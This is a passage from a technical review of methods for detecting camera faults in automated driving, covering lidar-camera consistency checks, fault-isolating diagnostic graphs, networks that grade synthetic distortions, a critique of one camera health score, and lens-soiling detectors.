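Training moves matching vectors together and mismatched vectors apart until the distance between the mismatched vectors reaches the margin *m*. The network ignores positions without a lidar point. In use, the fault score is the average distance over the remaining positions.

The training data needed no labels or real faults. Chen and colleagues took matching pairs from normal recordings and made mismatched ones in four ways. They swapped the image for one from 2 to 10 frames away, changed the assumed position and angle of the sensors by up to half a metre and 5 degrees, paired the points with an unrelated image, or scrambled the positions in the feature map.

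The tests used KITTI recordings from a single day, with 40 sequences for training and 3 for the final test. Half of the test examples were normal and half had a random fault. The network reached 98.1 out of 100 for the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of warnings that are correct against the share of faults caught. A version that judged each image as a whole scored 87.1, and one that included the empty positions scored 93.9. Blur, which had not appeared in training, raised the fault score, as did black patches that imitated an obstructed lens. The distance map showed high values where the patch was.

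These are good results for a method trained without camera faults, but they cover few of the ways cameras fail. All the faults were synthetic. Blur was the only camera fault in the test that produced the 98.1. Black patches were examined separately, and nobody added noise to the images. The network also works on frames shrunk to 621 by 188 pixels, about half their original width and height, which would average away some sensor noise before the comparison. Half of the test examples were faulty, so precision was much higher than it would be on a road, where faults are rare.

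The score uses only positions with a lidar point, so it does not cover the sky or anything else that returns no laser signal. Glare in the upper part of the frame could hide a traffic light without affecting the score. Lidar also measures distance, not colour, so it can't directly show whether the camera records a red light as red.

Chen and colleagues assume that both sensors will very rarely fail together and still agree. That seems reasonable for a broken lens or a loose cable, but less so for faults with a shared cause. If one late clock stamps the data from both sensors, the image and the lidar points match but are both out of date. Thick fog weakens both sensors, so although they may disagree, neither is a reliable reference. The method is better suited to detecting a frozen image, because the mismatch grows as the lidar points move, but it can't detect one while the car waits at a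 junction and nothing moves.

When the sensors disagree, the score does not identify the faulty one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using separate checks to rule out image faults and misalignment. They also expect slight mismatches to do little harm, so the warning threshold should depend on how much error the software that combines the sensor data can tolerate.

### Tracing a disagreement to its source

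*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) addresses how to identify which part of a perception system is at fault. It treats the system as a set of modules, such as a camera-based obstacle detector, a lidar-based one and a module that fuses their results. Each module and each output has a list of ways it can fail. Diagnostic tests check whether outputs are plausible and consistent with each other, and a diagnostic graph records which possible failures each test gives evidence about. The monitor doesn't need access to the modules' inner workings, and a version of the graph that covers several points in time can handle modules that run at different speeds.

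Suppose a car detects obstacles separately with camera, lidar and radar, then compares the results in pairs. The lidar and radar results match, but the camera's differ from both. A fault in the camera alone would explain this, as would simultaneous faults in the lidar and radar that produced the same wrong result. One of the algorithms that Antonante and colleagues propose looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the comparisons, so here it would identify the camera as faulty. With only a camera and a lidar, a fault in either one would explain a mismatch, so the algorithm could not determine which was faulty.

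Another algorithm uses probabilities to find the most likely fault. If the camera fails in one frame in 100 and the lidar in one in 1,000, independently of each other, a disagreement between the two is about ten times as likely to come from the camera. This method can settle cases that counting faults can't, but it requires failure rates, which Ceccarelli and Secci could not find for cameras. Antonante and colleagues also train a graph neural network on examples to match patterns of test results to faults.

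The amount of redundancy in a system limits how many faults any algorithm can identify. Antonante and colleagues derive guarantees from a model that Preparata, Metze and Chien devised for computers whose processors test each other. In that model, identifying up to *k* faulty processors with certainty requires at least 2*k* + 1 processors, so three for one fault and five for two. A car with one camera, one lidar and one radar is close to the minimum.

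Antonante and colleagues recreated several failures in a driving simulator and monitored Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Some of their algorithms were more accurate than common baselines and, in realistic scenarios, gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident. The algorithms typically ran in under five milliseconds. The work is limited by its use of a simulator and because the tests examine the outputs of perception, not the image. If the camera's obstacle list is wrong, the graph can trace the error to the camera's obstacle detector, but a dirty lens and a sharp image of an unfamiliar vehicle can produce the same wrong list. Measuring noise or blur in the image could help distinguish these two causes.

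Shared faults can also make the smallest explanation wrong. In the example with three sensors, suppose the lidar and the radar get their timestamps from the same late clock. They agree with each other and disagree with the camera, so the algorithm identifies the camera as faulty, although it is the only correct sensor. To find the real fault, the system needs evidence that does not depend on that clock, such as a time signal from a separate source.

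## Networks trained to recognise and grade distortions

A noise-detection network learns from examples to distinguish distortions, such as rain and defocus, and to estimate how strong each one is. A noise estimate or a distance from clean images can show that a frame is unusual, but usually can't do either of these. Because labelled images of real faults are scarce, engineers use software to add distortions to clean images and train the network to identify the type and strength of what they added.

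### Making the training images

For each training example, the software takes a clean photograph, picks a type of distortion and applies it at a random severity. The type and severity become the labels, which makes them exact and avoids manual annotation. The software leaves some photographs clean, because a network trained only on distorted images would not learn to rate any image as undistorted.

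Morales and Habibi (2025), in *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets*, simulate blur, high exposure, low exposure and noise, each on a scale from 0 to 100%, where 100% is the strongest distortion they considered realistic. For high exposure they multiply the brightness by 1 + 3 × level, and for low exposure they divide by the same number. At 100% this factor is 4, so a pixel with a brightness of 100 drops to 25 when underexposed. When overexposed it would rise to 400, but it is clipped to 255, the maximum an 8-bit image can store.

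For noise, they add an independent random value to each pixel. This noise lacks the dependence on brightness and the correlation between neighbouring pixels that noise has in a finished camera picture. A network trained on it could learn to recognise the artificial pattern and miss the real one.

A severity label is exact only on the scale of the software that produced it. Because such scales don't match, Becker and colleagues, in their taxonomy of distortions, compare each distorted image with its clean original and report the measured difference alongside the level. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for ordinary 8-bit images is

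ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives a mean squared error of 100 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 28 decibels. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels gives the same ratio, although it would probably harm an object detector much less. Becker and colleagues therefore use these measures to describe a distortion rather than to predict how it affects perception.

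### What the network can output

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows with the error in the network's output. To report which distortions are present, the network gives each type a probability *p*. The label *y* is 1 if the software added that distortion and 0 if it did not. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[*y* × ln *p* + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

If a distortion is present, a predicted probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Each distortion type has its own probability, so the network can detect both rain and a dirty lens in the same frame. When a network is designed to select a single type, its probabilities sum to 1, and the loss is −ln of the probability assigned to the correct type.

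Severity can be a number between 0 and 1. A common loss for it is smooth L1, which is half the squared error for errors below 1 and linear above that. Errors on this scale can't exceed 1, so the linear part never applies. An error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.005, and an error of 0.3 gives a loss nine times as large. Morales and Habibi instead divide the scale into 11 levels and train the network to choose one. Ordinary cross-entropy ignores the order of the levels, so if the network gives the correct level the same probability, the loss is the same whether it mistakes 30% for 40% or for 100%.

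A network can also map the damaged regions by giving every pixel a probability of being damaged. It is trained with binary cross-entropy, which compares this map with a mask of the pixels that software altered to simulate the damage. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, produce such masks for a spacecraft that navigates around a comet by camera, simulating faults such as dust on the lens, broken pixels and stray sunlight. A mask that covers only a broken site on the sensor would be too small, because the site corrupts neighbouring pixels when the ISP reconstructs the colours. Pixels damaged by radiation grow brighter with exposure time, so the same fault can be faint in one frame and obvious in the next.

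*Onboard-Targeted Segmentation of Straylight in Space Camera Sensors* (2026) describes a network that maps solar flares in space camera images and is small enough to run on space-qualified computers. The evaluation gives more weight to finding the flare than to tracing its edge, which suits a navigation system that mainly has to determine whether a frame is reliable.

Engineers train a network with several outputs on a weighted sum of their losses, and the weights affect what the network learns best. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026), which is about adapting the vision models in smart glasses after deployment, offers a way to set the weights automatically. Its network has a separate output for each of four stages of the imaging process. Each output has a class for every combination of distortion and severity at its stage, plus one for no distortion. The four outputs have 3, 5, 9 and 7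 classes, 24 in total, whereas a single output would need 3 × 5 × 9 × 7 = 945 classes to cover the same combinations.

An output with nine classes starts with a larger loss than one with three, because guessing costs ln 9 = 2.2 in the first case and ln 3 = 1.1 in the second. In a plain sum, the harder stage would dominate. Task-uncertainty weighting, the method used here, commonly takes the form

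total loss = sum over stages of (*L* / σ² + ln σ)

where *L* is the loss of one stage and training adjusts σ along with the rest of the network. For a fixed *L*, the total is lowest when σ² = 2*L*, so the weight 1/σ² becomes 1/(2*L*). The nine-class output then starts with a weight of 0.23 and the three-class output with 0.46, and both contribute equally. Once the network has estimated the distortions, the software applies them to clean images in the same order, which produces imitations of what the glasses recorded.

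Becker and colleagues manage without type or severity labels in their work on self-aware object detection. They apply the same random chain of distortions to two different photographs and train the network to place the pair close together in a feature space. It also has to push apart images with different chains. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −ln [exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + sum of exp(*s*⁻/τ))]

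where *s*⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair, *s*⁻ is the similarity to each mismatched image, and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.1, a matching similarity of 0.9 and one mismatched image at 0.5, the loss is 0.02. If the mismatched image is also at 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69. The two photographs in a pair show different scenes, so the network can't match them by their content and has to use the distortion. Becker and colleagues also shrink the distorted images and resize them to make near-matches that the network must still tell apart.

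The monitor then averages the positions of clean images into one reference point and scores each new image by its distance from that point. At the highest severity, the images fell into clear groups by type of distortion, although the network had never been trained on type labels. This also worked for distortions that differed from those in training. Becker and colleagues run the network as a side branch so that training it to notice distortion does not reduce the object detector's accuracy.

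### Networks for vehicles

Morales and Habibi trained a small U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again, to recognise the distortion level in pictures from the nuScenes driving dataset. It chose the correct level for 62% of 10,086 test images, with near misses counted as errors. Always choosing the same level would have been correct for about 10%. A similar network for radar reached 21%.

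The test was narrow, however. The training images came from two scenes of about 20 seconds each, and the roughly 10,000 test images all came from one scene on a single stretch of road. The image totals are consistent with 480 original training frames and 246 original test frames, each in 41 versions (one clean, plus four distortions at ten levels each). Morales and Habibi also left out night scenes, so the result does not show whether the network can distinguish an underexposed image from a correctly exposed picture of a dark street.

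The network outputs the level of distortion but not its type. Morales and Habibi suggest that a car could use the level to switch to another object detector or to filter the noise. The level alone might be enough for switching, but filtering would also require the type, because a filter that suppresses noise makes a blurred image worse.

In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach, identifying the type of fault but not its severity. They had repeatedly heated and cooled car cameras to imitate ageing and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness, so they looked for faults that are either present or absent. These include bad weather, dirt, ice, fogging and permanent sensor defects. They trained on mostly real images, combining recordings from their reliability tests with public driving datasets, and physically induced further faults where they had too few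 examples.

Wan and colleagues' most accurate network, ConvNeXt, reached an accuracy of 97.2% and a macro F1 of 0.981. F1 combines recall with the share of warnings that are correct, and macro F1 weights every fault type equally. They chose MViT instead, which scored 96.7% and 0.978, because it did better on datasets it had not been trained on. This was probably the right choice, because if the foggy pictures come from one dataset and the icy ones from another, a network can score well by recognising the camera or the city instead of the fog or ice, and only testing on new data will reveal this.

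The 97.2% can't be compared with the 62% from nuScenes, because naming a fault is a different task from grading one in steps of 10%. Wan and colleagues also tested a YOLO object detector on the road. Its mean average precision was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf covering part of the lens, on 50 to 60 images each. These results show how much the faults harmed detection, but not how often the monitor would have caught them.

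A camera can also supply information about distortion that is not in the image. *RMR-P* (2026), a system that restores images for road-surface inspection, estimates eight values between 0 and 1 from each photograph. Three describe motion, four describe defocus, noise, low light and compression, and the last is overall severity. The network combines these estimates with a separate record of the distortion, adjusting the weight of each source for each value. In the experiments, the record came from the program that distorted the image, but on a real vehicle it would come from measurements such as exposure time, gain, speed and gyroscope readings.

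Such measurements can resolve cases that are ambiguous from the image alone. If a car turns at 20 degrees a second and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the view shifts by 0.2 degrees, which is 4 pixels for a camera that records 20 pixels per degree. A blur much longer than that must have another cause. During training, *RMR-P* sometimes drops or slightly alters the record so that the network does not learn to rely on every value being exact.

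### Aher's camera health score

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, preprint, May 2026) describes a monitor for advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) that combines almost all of these outputs in one network. From a single colour image, the monitor estimates which of twelve distortions are present, how severe each one is, which regions are unreliable and how healthy the image is overall.

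The training images are KITTI street scenes with one distortion, or at most two that could plausibly occur together. Severity is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. For fog and defocus, the software first estimates the distance to each part of the scene, because both depend on it. The fog formula is

foggy pixel = clean pixel × *t* + *A* × (1 − *t*)

where *A* is the brightness of the fog and *t* is the share of light that gets through, which falls with distance. Take a dark car with a brightness of 50 in front of a pale wall at 200, in fog with a brightness of 220. Close by, with *t* = 0.9, they come out at 67 and 202, and the car remains easy to see. Far away, with *t* = 0.3, they come out at 169 and 214, and the contrast has fallen from 150 levels to 45. The finished monitor needs no distance estimate.

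The network is EfficientNet-B2, a compact image classifier that had already learned from the ImageNet photograph collection. Separate outputs on top of it estimate presence, severity and health, and another uses an intermediate layer, which keeps more spatial detail, to draw the map. The health score combines the twelve severities *s*:

health = product over all distortions of (1 − *s*)^*w*

Aher set the weight *w* of each distortion by hand. At a severity of 0.3, an obstructed lens (weight 1.84) gives 0.7^1.84 = 0.52, and compression (weight 0.76) gives 0.7^0.76 = 0.76. If both are present, the score is 0.52 × 0.76 = 0.40. Because the formula multiplies these values, one severe fault can pull the score close to zero even if everything else is fine, whereas an average over twelve distortions would hide that fault. Scores from 0.9 upwards count as healthy, those from 0.6 to 0.9 as degraded,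 and those below 0.6 as critical. Aher suggests that the car could keep a longer distance when the score is degraded, and hand over to the driver or stop safely when it is critical.

Training combines five losses. Binary cross-entropy is the loss for presence (weight 1) and for the map (weight 0.5). Smooth L1 is the loss for severity (weight 2) and applies only to the distortions that are present. The last two losses (weight 1 each) apply to two health scores, one that the network outputs directly and one calculated from its severity estimates. The calculated score ties overall health to a diagnosis that an engineer can inspect.

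On distorted KITTI images, the monitor's health score had an average error of 0.064. It recognised the twelve distortion types with a mean average precision of 0.891, where 1 would mean that, for every type, all affected images ranked above all others. Without the map, the error rose to 0.081 and the precision fell to 0.854, so learning where the damage lies seems to help the network judge the whole image. A baseline using an older network, ResNet-50, had an error of 0.124 and a precision of 0.782. The full monitor takes 2.3 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card.

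Aher also tested the monitor on DAWN, a collection of real driving photographs in bad weather, without further training. It identified fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2% (the average of the recall for each kind of weather), which is encouraging for a network trained only on synthetic distortions. DAWN has no true health values, so the monitor's health score remains untested on these photographs.

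The same formula, with the same hand-set weights, gives the target health score for every training and test image. If Aher had doubled the weight for compression, the target at severity 0.3 would have been 0.58 instead of 0.76, and a retrained network could have matched it just as closely. The low health error of 0.064 therefore shows that the network can recover the severities and reproduce the formula, but not that the formula describes the danger to perception. Aher examined that separately by comparing the score with an object detector.

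### How early the warnings came

The comparison used YOLOv8n, a small YOLO model that was not used to train the monitor. Aher applied each of the twelve distortion types to the KITTI validation images, at severities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The monitor warned when the health score fell below 0.8, and Aher counted the object detector as failed when its average precision (AP) fell by 20% from its value on clean images. The lead is the severity at failure minus the severity at the warning. In the table, the third column is calculated from Aher's formula, and the last two columns give measured results.

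| Distortion | Weight | Severity at which the formula drops below 0.8 | Lead over the object detector | Correlation between health score and AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens obstruction | 1.84 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Glare | 1.65 | 0.13 | no failure | 0.89 |
| Motion blur | 1.54 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Defocus | 1.54 | 0.13 | no failure | −0.91 |
| Fog | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
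| Snow | 1.20 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Sensor noise | 1.05 | 0.19 | no failure | 0.73 |
| Exposure shift | 0.95 | 0.21 | no failure | 0.90 |
| Vignetting (dark corners) | 0.77 | 0.25 | no failure | 0.75 |
| Compression | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The average lead over the seven distortions that caused a failure was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between distortions. Lead is measured in units of severity, so the warning time it gives depends on how fast the image gets worse. If fog thickened steadily from nothing to the maximum in 20 minutes, its lead of 0.50 would give ten minutes' notice. Lens obstruction has the same lead in the table, but mud that covers the lens between one frame and the next gives no notice. Averaging across distortion types is also doubtful, because their severity scales don't match.

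The lead of 0.90 for compression is possible only if the monitor warned at a severity of 0.1 or lower, because no severity in the test exceeded 1. At 0.1 the formula gives compression a health score of 0.92, which is in the healthy range, but the network must have scored those images below 0.8, well under its target.

Other distortions may show the same tendency. Aher repeated the test with warning thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the average lead was 0.44, 0.47 and 0.47. Aher takes this stability as a sign that the result doesn't depend on one particular threshold. By the formula, though, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 should have made all seven warnings come one step of 0.1 earlier, increasing the average lead by 0.1. The average lead did not change, which suggests that the monitor was already warning at the faintest distortion in the test, or perhaps on some clean images.

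Aher does not report a false alarm rate on clean images. Without one, the lead means little, because a monitor that warned on every frame would have the longest possible lead.

The same gap weakens the comparison with other monitors. At the chosen threshold of 0.8, BRISQUE, NIQE and a similar score called PIQE gave no warning before the object detector failed, and neither did the detector's own confidence. A monitor based on distance from clean images had a lead of 0.19. But that threshold means something different on each scale, and a stricter one would make any of these monitors warn sooner. A fair test would set every method to the same false alarm rate on clean images and then compare the leads.

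Aher also reports that the health score has a correlation of 0.95 with the object detector's AP on the distortions that caused failures, compared with 0.90 for the detector's confidence and 0.73 for NIQE. The seven separate correlations in the table average only 0.83, so the 0.95 must come from another calculation, perhaps one that pools the data. High correlations are also easy to obtain in this kind of test, because both the health score and the AP usually fall as severity rises. Even a monitor that only measured severity would correlate strongly with AP.

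### Warnings without a failure

The monitor triggered on all twelve distortions, but the object detector reached the failure limit on only seven. With the other five, every warning was premature or unnecessary for this object detector. Sensor noise, for example, triggers a warning by the formula at a severity of about 0.19 and becomes critical at about 0.39, when the car might hand over to its driver. The object detector did not fail even at maximum severity.

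The hand-set weights do not match the measured harm very closely either. Aher gave the four largest weights to lens obstruction, glare, motion blur and defocus, reasoning that these can quickly destroy evidence in a critical part of the image. But glare and defocus never caused a failure, and with defocus, AP tended to rise as the health score fell. Compression has the lowest weight and did cause a failure, though only at a severity of 0.9 or 1.

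Aher defends the cautious warnings by arguing that the score is meant to describe the camera's input, not one object detector's confidence, and that a safety monitor should flag poor conditions early, even while the detector still produces output. On this view, the five distortions without a failure are informative because they show the monitor responding before any measurable loss.

The argument that a warning can be useful even when no failure follows has some merit, because the test used only one small object detector and an average over many images. A lane finder might fail sooner, and an obstruction that barely changes the average can still hide a pedestrian. Aher attributes the low correlation of 0.25 for lens obstruction to the score dropping sharply while AP falls only if the obstruction covers a labelled object. But this experiment can neither support nor refute the argument, because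 if a warning counts as useful whether or not a failure follows, no result would show that the monitor warns too often. Aher does accept that too many false warnings would make the system less available and reduce drivers' trust.

The map could make warnings more selective. Aher proposes averaging the predicted unreliability inside each box the object detector draws, so that a car behind a smear gets a low reliability and a car in a clear area keeps a high one. This takes very little computation, but it can't help with objects the detector missed, because they have no boxes.

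Aher lists further limits. Synthetic images do not reproduce the mixtures found on real roads, such as spray, reflections and a dirty windscreen together, and the score may come out too low on these mixtures. The boundaries at 0.9 and 0.6 are not safety limits, and engineers would have to set them again for each vehicle, camera position and type of road. The twelve types leave out, among others, dead pixels, failed colour channels, misaligned lenses and wipers crossing the view. The monitor processes one frame at a time, so it cannot distinguish a passing obstruction from one that stays. The controlled tests used only the KITTI dataset. Aher concludes that the score should support other safety mechanisms and not be used alone.

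### Results on new footage

Results from a related network suggest that the KITTI figures may not hold elsewhere. For *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) filmed ten short clips, three of them at night, with an action camera behind the windscreen in Michigan in April 2026. Applying each of twelve distortions at five severities produced 600 distorted clips. A network called PerceptionHealthNet then estimated the same health score. Aher does not state whether it is the network from the KITTI tests, so the poor results below may not apply directly to that monitor.

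The correlation between the estimated score and the target was only 0.34. The clean clips, whose target is 1, scored 0.38 on average, and the distorted ones 0.28. With the boundaries from the KITTI work, the average clean clip would count as critical. Two of the night clips scored 0.15 and 0.18, lower than many distorted clips. The network reported vignetting, a lens fault, in both, apparently because the street was naturally dark.

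Accuracy varied widely between distortions. The estimates correlated fairly well with the target for underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73), but only weakly for defocus (0.12) and compression (0.09). The correlation for sensor noise was negative (−0.16). The average score for noisy clips rose from 0.39 at the lowest severity to 0.52 at the middle one, so the network rated noisier clips as healthier.

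Image size may be part of the reason. Aher measured the KITTI monitor's speed on 224 by 224 pixel images. If PerceptionHealthNet works at the same size, and the software averages pixels when it shrinks a 1,280 by 720 frame, each new pixel combines about 18 old ones, which reduces independent noise to less than a quarter of its strength. The dataset also stores its clips as compressed video, which tends to discard faint grain. Fine noise could then largely disappear before reaching the network, while underexposure and strong motion blur would survive. Aher advises checking the threshold on clean clips before using the estimated score to filter images.

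## Detecting dirt, water and other obstructions on the lens

Dirt on a lens usually damages only part of the image, so a single score for the whole frame, such as Aher's health score, does not show where the damage is. The dirt stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it, which helps a monitor distinguish it from fog or a dark object. Engineers can collect training data with real distortions by putting mud or water on a lens, driving around and outlining the affected areas in the recordings.

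Soiling is worst on the wide-angle fisheye cameras that cars use for parking, because these are mounted on the outside, where tyres splash them with mud, while a front camera usually sits behind the windscreen. Much of the early research came from Valeo, a supplier of car parts. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) says a soiling monitor can be used to start a system that sprays the lens with warm water, to lower the confidence assigned to what the car perceives through the dirty areas, and to choose a method of restoring the image. False alarms can trigger unnecessary washes, which use up water from a small tank.

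### Labels for images, tiles and pixels

The simplest output is a label for the whole image. SoilingNet uses two, which can apply together: "opaque" if dirt completely hides part of the scene, and "transparent" if part of the scene is blurred or deformed but its colours still show. The labels describe the effect rather than the material, so thick water can count as opaque. The dataset contains 76,448 frames, about half of them clean. The paper describes its image-level accuracy as high, but in its comparison of training methods, the version that shares its first layers with an object detector has a recall of only 55% at a false alarm rate of 14%.

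In *WoodScape*, Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues (2019) released 5,000 soiled and clean images with hand-drawn outlines, the first public dataset of its kind. Their small baseline network scored 84.5% for image labels. This score is the number of labels shared by the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if an image contains two kinds of soiling and the network reports only the opaque kind, it scores 50% on that image.

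A single label for the whole image can trigger lens cleaning, but the perception software also needs the location of the unreliable areas. A second version of SoilingNet therefore labels tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. Its recall was about 99% or higher on all four cameras, but only 59% of its warnings were correct on the front camera and 71% on the right one.

A single label can be misleading when a tile contains several kinds of soiling. In *TiledSoilingNet*, Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020) give the example of a tile that a network scores as 47% clean, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque. The tile is labelled clean because that score is the largest, although the three kinds of soiling add up to 53%. Their network instead estimates the share of each tile that each class covers. They collected 105,987 images and divided each into a four-by-four grid of tiles. The estimates were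 typically off by about ten percentage points. The part of the network that estimates coverage runs about ten times as fast as one that labels every pixel, and it can learn from rough outlines.

Das and colleagues also tested the single-label version. It correctly labelled 91% of clean tiles, 89% of opaque ones, 70% of semi-transparent ones and 58% of transparent ones. Most of the errors on soiled tiles mistook one kind of soiling for another. If any label other than "clean" counts as a warning, their figures give a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 9%.

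The most detailed detection methods label every pixel. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained nine standard segmentation networks on the public WoodScape images. These images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the official split puts frames from the same run in both the training and the test set, so a network could be tested on a stain it had memorised. Before training, the researchers re-split the data to keep each run together. The best network then labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly, and a larger version of it reached 94.5%.

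Beránek and colleagues conclude that labelling pixels is better than labelling tiles, citing an accuracy of 87.4% for the tile-based TiledSoilingNet. The comparison doesn't support this. They describe TiledSoilingNet's tiles as 4 by 4 pixels, but Das and colleagues divided the whole image into 4 by 4 tiles, and 87.4% is the share of those large tiles labelled correctly. The test images also differ, as Beránek and colleagues acknowledge.

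Errors in the labels limit how well any of these scores can measure accuracy. Beránek and colleagues found 685 images with plainly wrong outlines, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 in which annotators had applied the classes inconsistently. If these groups don't overlap, they make up more than half of the dataset. Training on a cleaned selection gave about the same accuracy as training on everything, but the test images kept their original labels, so a network that outlined a stain better than the annotator would have scored lower. *Ensemble-based Semi-supervised Learning to Improve Noisy Soiling Annotations in Autonomous Driving* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2021) uses several networks together to find and correct doubtful outlines, and reports significantly better results after training on the corrected ones.

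### Artificial dirt

Recording real soiling is slow, and it never yields a clean copy of the same picture. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Get Dirty*, therefore generated dirt with a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to translate between two collections of pictures, here clean and soiled, without needing matched pairs. CycleGAN alters the whole picture, so a second network locates the generated dirt and produces a mask *m* between 0 (no dirt) and 1 (opaque). Software softens the edge of the mask and blends the two pictures:

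new pixel = (1 − *m*) × clean pixel + *m* × soiled pixel

A clean pixel of 100 and a mud pixel of 40 blend to 70 at the edge of a stain, where the mask value *m* is 0.5. The mask also serves as the label. DirtyGAN, a more elaborate version, generates new stain shapes by interpolating between real ones.

Generated images of dirt helped train a soiling network when added to real images, but were a poor replacement for them. Trained on 8,000 real images, the network reached 74% accuracy on 2,000 real test images. Adding 8,000 generated images raised accuracy to 92%, while adding 8,000 flipped and recoloured copies of the real images instead left it below 80%. Training on generated images alone gave an accuracy of 47%.

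Each generated image had a clean original, which also made it possible to measure how much soiling harms segmentation. A segmentation model scored 56.6% on clean WoodScape images and 34.8% on soiled ones. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. Training on soiled images raised the score on soiled images to 48.2% but lowered the score on clean ones to 52.1%. The training labels came from the clean originals, so the model learned to fill in what probably lay behind the dirt. A car would still need a soiling monitor to flag those parts of the output as guesses.

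### The share of the view that remains usable

ClearSightNet, a network from the chip maker NVIDIA, marks the areas of a camera image that are fully occluded, by mud or snow for example, and those where water drops, glare or fog reduce visibility. It then reports the percentage of the image in each category, according to Bajpayee in *DRIVE Labs*, the company's own engineering series. The car can use these figures to refuse to start an automated function, ask the driver to clean the lens or lower its confidence in the camera. ClearSightNet takes about 0.7 milliseconds per frame on a separate graphics processor and 1.3 on one built into NVIDIA's Xavier car computer.

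Bajpayee reports speed but no other measure of performance. He gives no recall, false alarm rate or description of the test data, and does not specify the percentage at which a car should react. He also states that perception generally fails completely in occluded areas and often fails partially in the others, but gives no measurements to support this.

Even a perfectly measured percentage leaves out a lot. Take a frame of 1,280 by 800 pixels with a patch of mud 160 pixels wide and 192 high. The patch covers 30,720 of 1,024,000 pixels, or 3%. Behind it stands the only pedestrian in the scene. In a four-by-four grid each tile has 320 by 200 pixels, and suppose the patch lies entirely within one of them. Monitors that made no errors would report the following:

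| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| Label for the image | Opaque soiling present |
| Largest class in each tile | All 16 tiles clean |
| Coverage of each tile | One tile 48% opaque, the others 0% |
| Label for each pixel | Position and outline of the patch |
| Share of the view that remains usable | 97% |

Mud covers only 3% of this frame, but the object detector misses every pedestrian in it. The same patch over the sky would give the same percentage and do no harm. A monitor could count only the part of the image where the car will drive or people might step into its path. If that part makes up 10% of the frame and contains all the mud, the mud blocks 30% of it, which is a much better reason to slow down. No version of the calculation can show that somebody is in the blocked area, so the car has to treat that area as unknown, not empty.

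The percentage also does not account for what other sensors cover. Cars increasingly combine several cameras into one overhead map, where a neighbouring camera may fill the gap. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) points out that SoilingNet, TiledSoilingNet and DirtyGAN were all studied on camera views alone, without measuring the effect on such a map.

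### Telling a stain from a dark object

A lump of mud on the lens can look like a black car in a single frame, but over several seconds of driving, the mud stays in the same place in the image while the car moves. The Valeo networks process one frame at a time, although Uřičář and colleagues note in their work on artificial dirt that a monitor could use the dirt's fixed position.

A simple way to detect dirt on a lens is to record how much each pixel varies over time. Suppose a clear pixel takes the values 40, 120, 90, 160 and 70 in five frames as the scene passes, a standard deviation of 41. A pixel behind dried mud might take the values 38, 40, 39, 41 and 42, a standard deviation of 1.4. The method also works for translucent dirt. If a film lets through half the light from the scene and adds a constant haze, it halves the variation, so the clear pixel's standard deviation falls from 41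 to about 20. Comparing a pixel's variation with that of its neighbours gives a rough estimate of how transparent the dirt is, if similar scenery passes in front of them all.

This method works only when the scene moves across the image. When the car waits at a junction, every pixel is steady, and a lorry that the car follows at a constant distance can look like a stain. The car's own bodywork always looks like one, so the software has to mask it out. Possenti and colleagues list dust on the image sensor separately from mud on the outer surface. The dust makes dark spots that stay fixed in the image, as mud does, but washing removes only the mud, so a spot that remains after several washes is probably inside the camera or permanent damage.

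Other frames can also show what a stain hides. *Let's See Clearly* (2021) restores each video frame from those before and after it, since the camera's movement exposes the hidden parts of the scene at other moments. A moving car can't wait long for later frames, so it would have to rely mainly on earlier ones. *Feature-Aligned Video Raindrop Removal with Temporal Constraints* (2022) also recovers the background from adjacent frames, but notes that tracking each pixel's motion through raindrops is likely to be inaccurate.

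Earlier frames would help in the mud example if the pedestrian had been visible before passing behind the patch. They may not help in the most dangerous case, when the car and the pedestrian are on course to collide. If the car drives straight and the pedestrian walks steadily, the pedestrian stays in nearly the same direction as seen from the car. The patch can then hide the pedestrian in frame after frame, until they appear larger than the patch.

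### A monitor for covered surveillance cameras

A fixed camera makes comparison over time easier because the background hardly changes. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for surveillance cameras that needs no training. It detects lens obstructions that remove most of the image's texture, and abrupt changes to the whole image.

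For each frame the monitor calculates the mean brightness and the texture, which is the average difference between neighbouring pixels. It compares both with a clean reference, the average of the last 12 frames that it accepted as clean. The monitor reports a covered lens if

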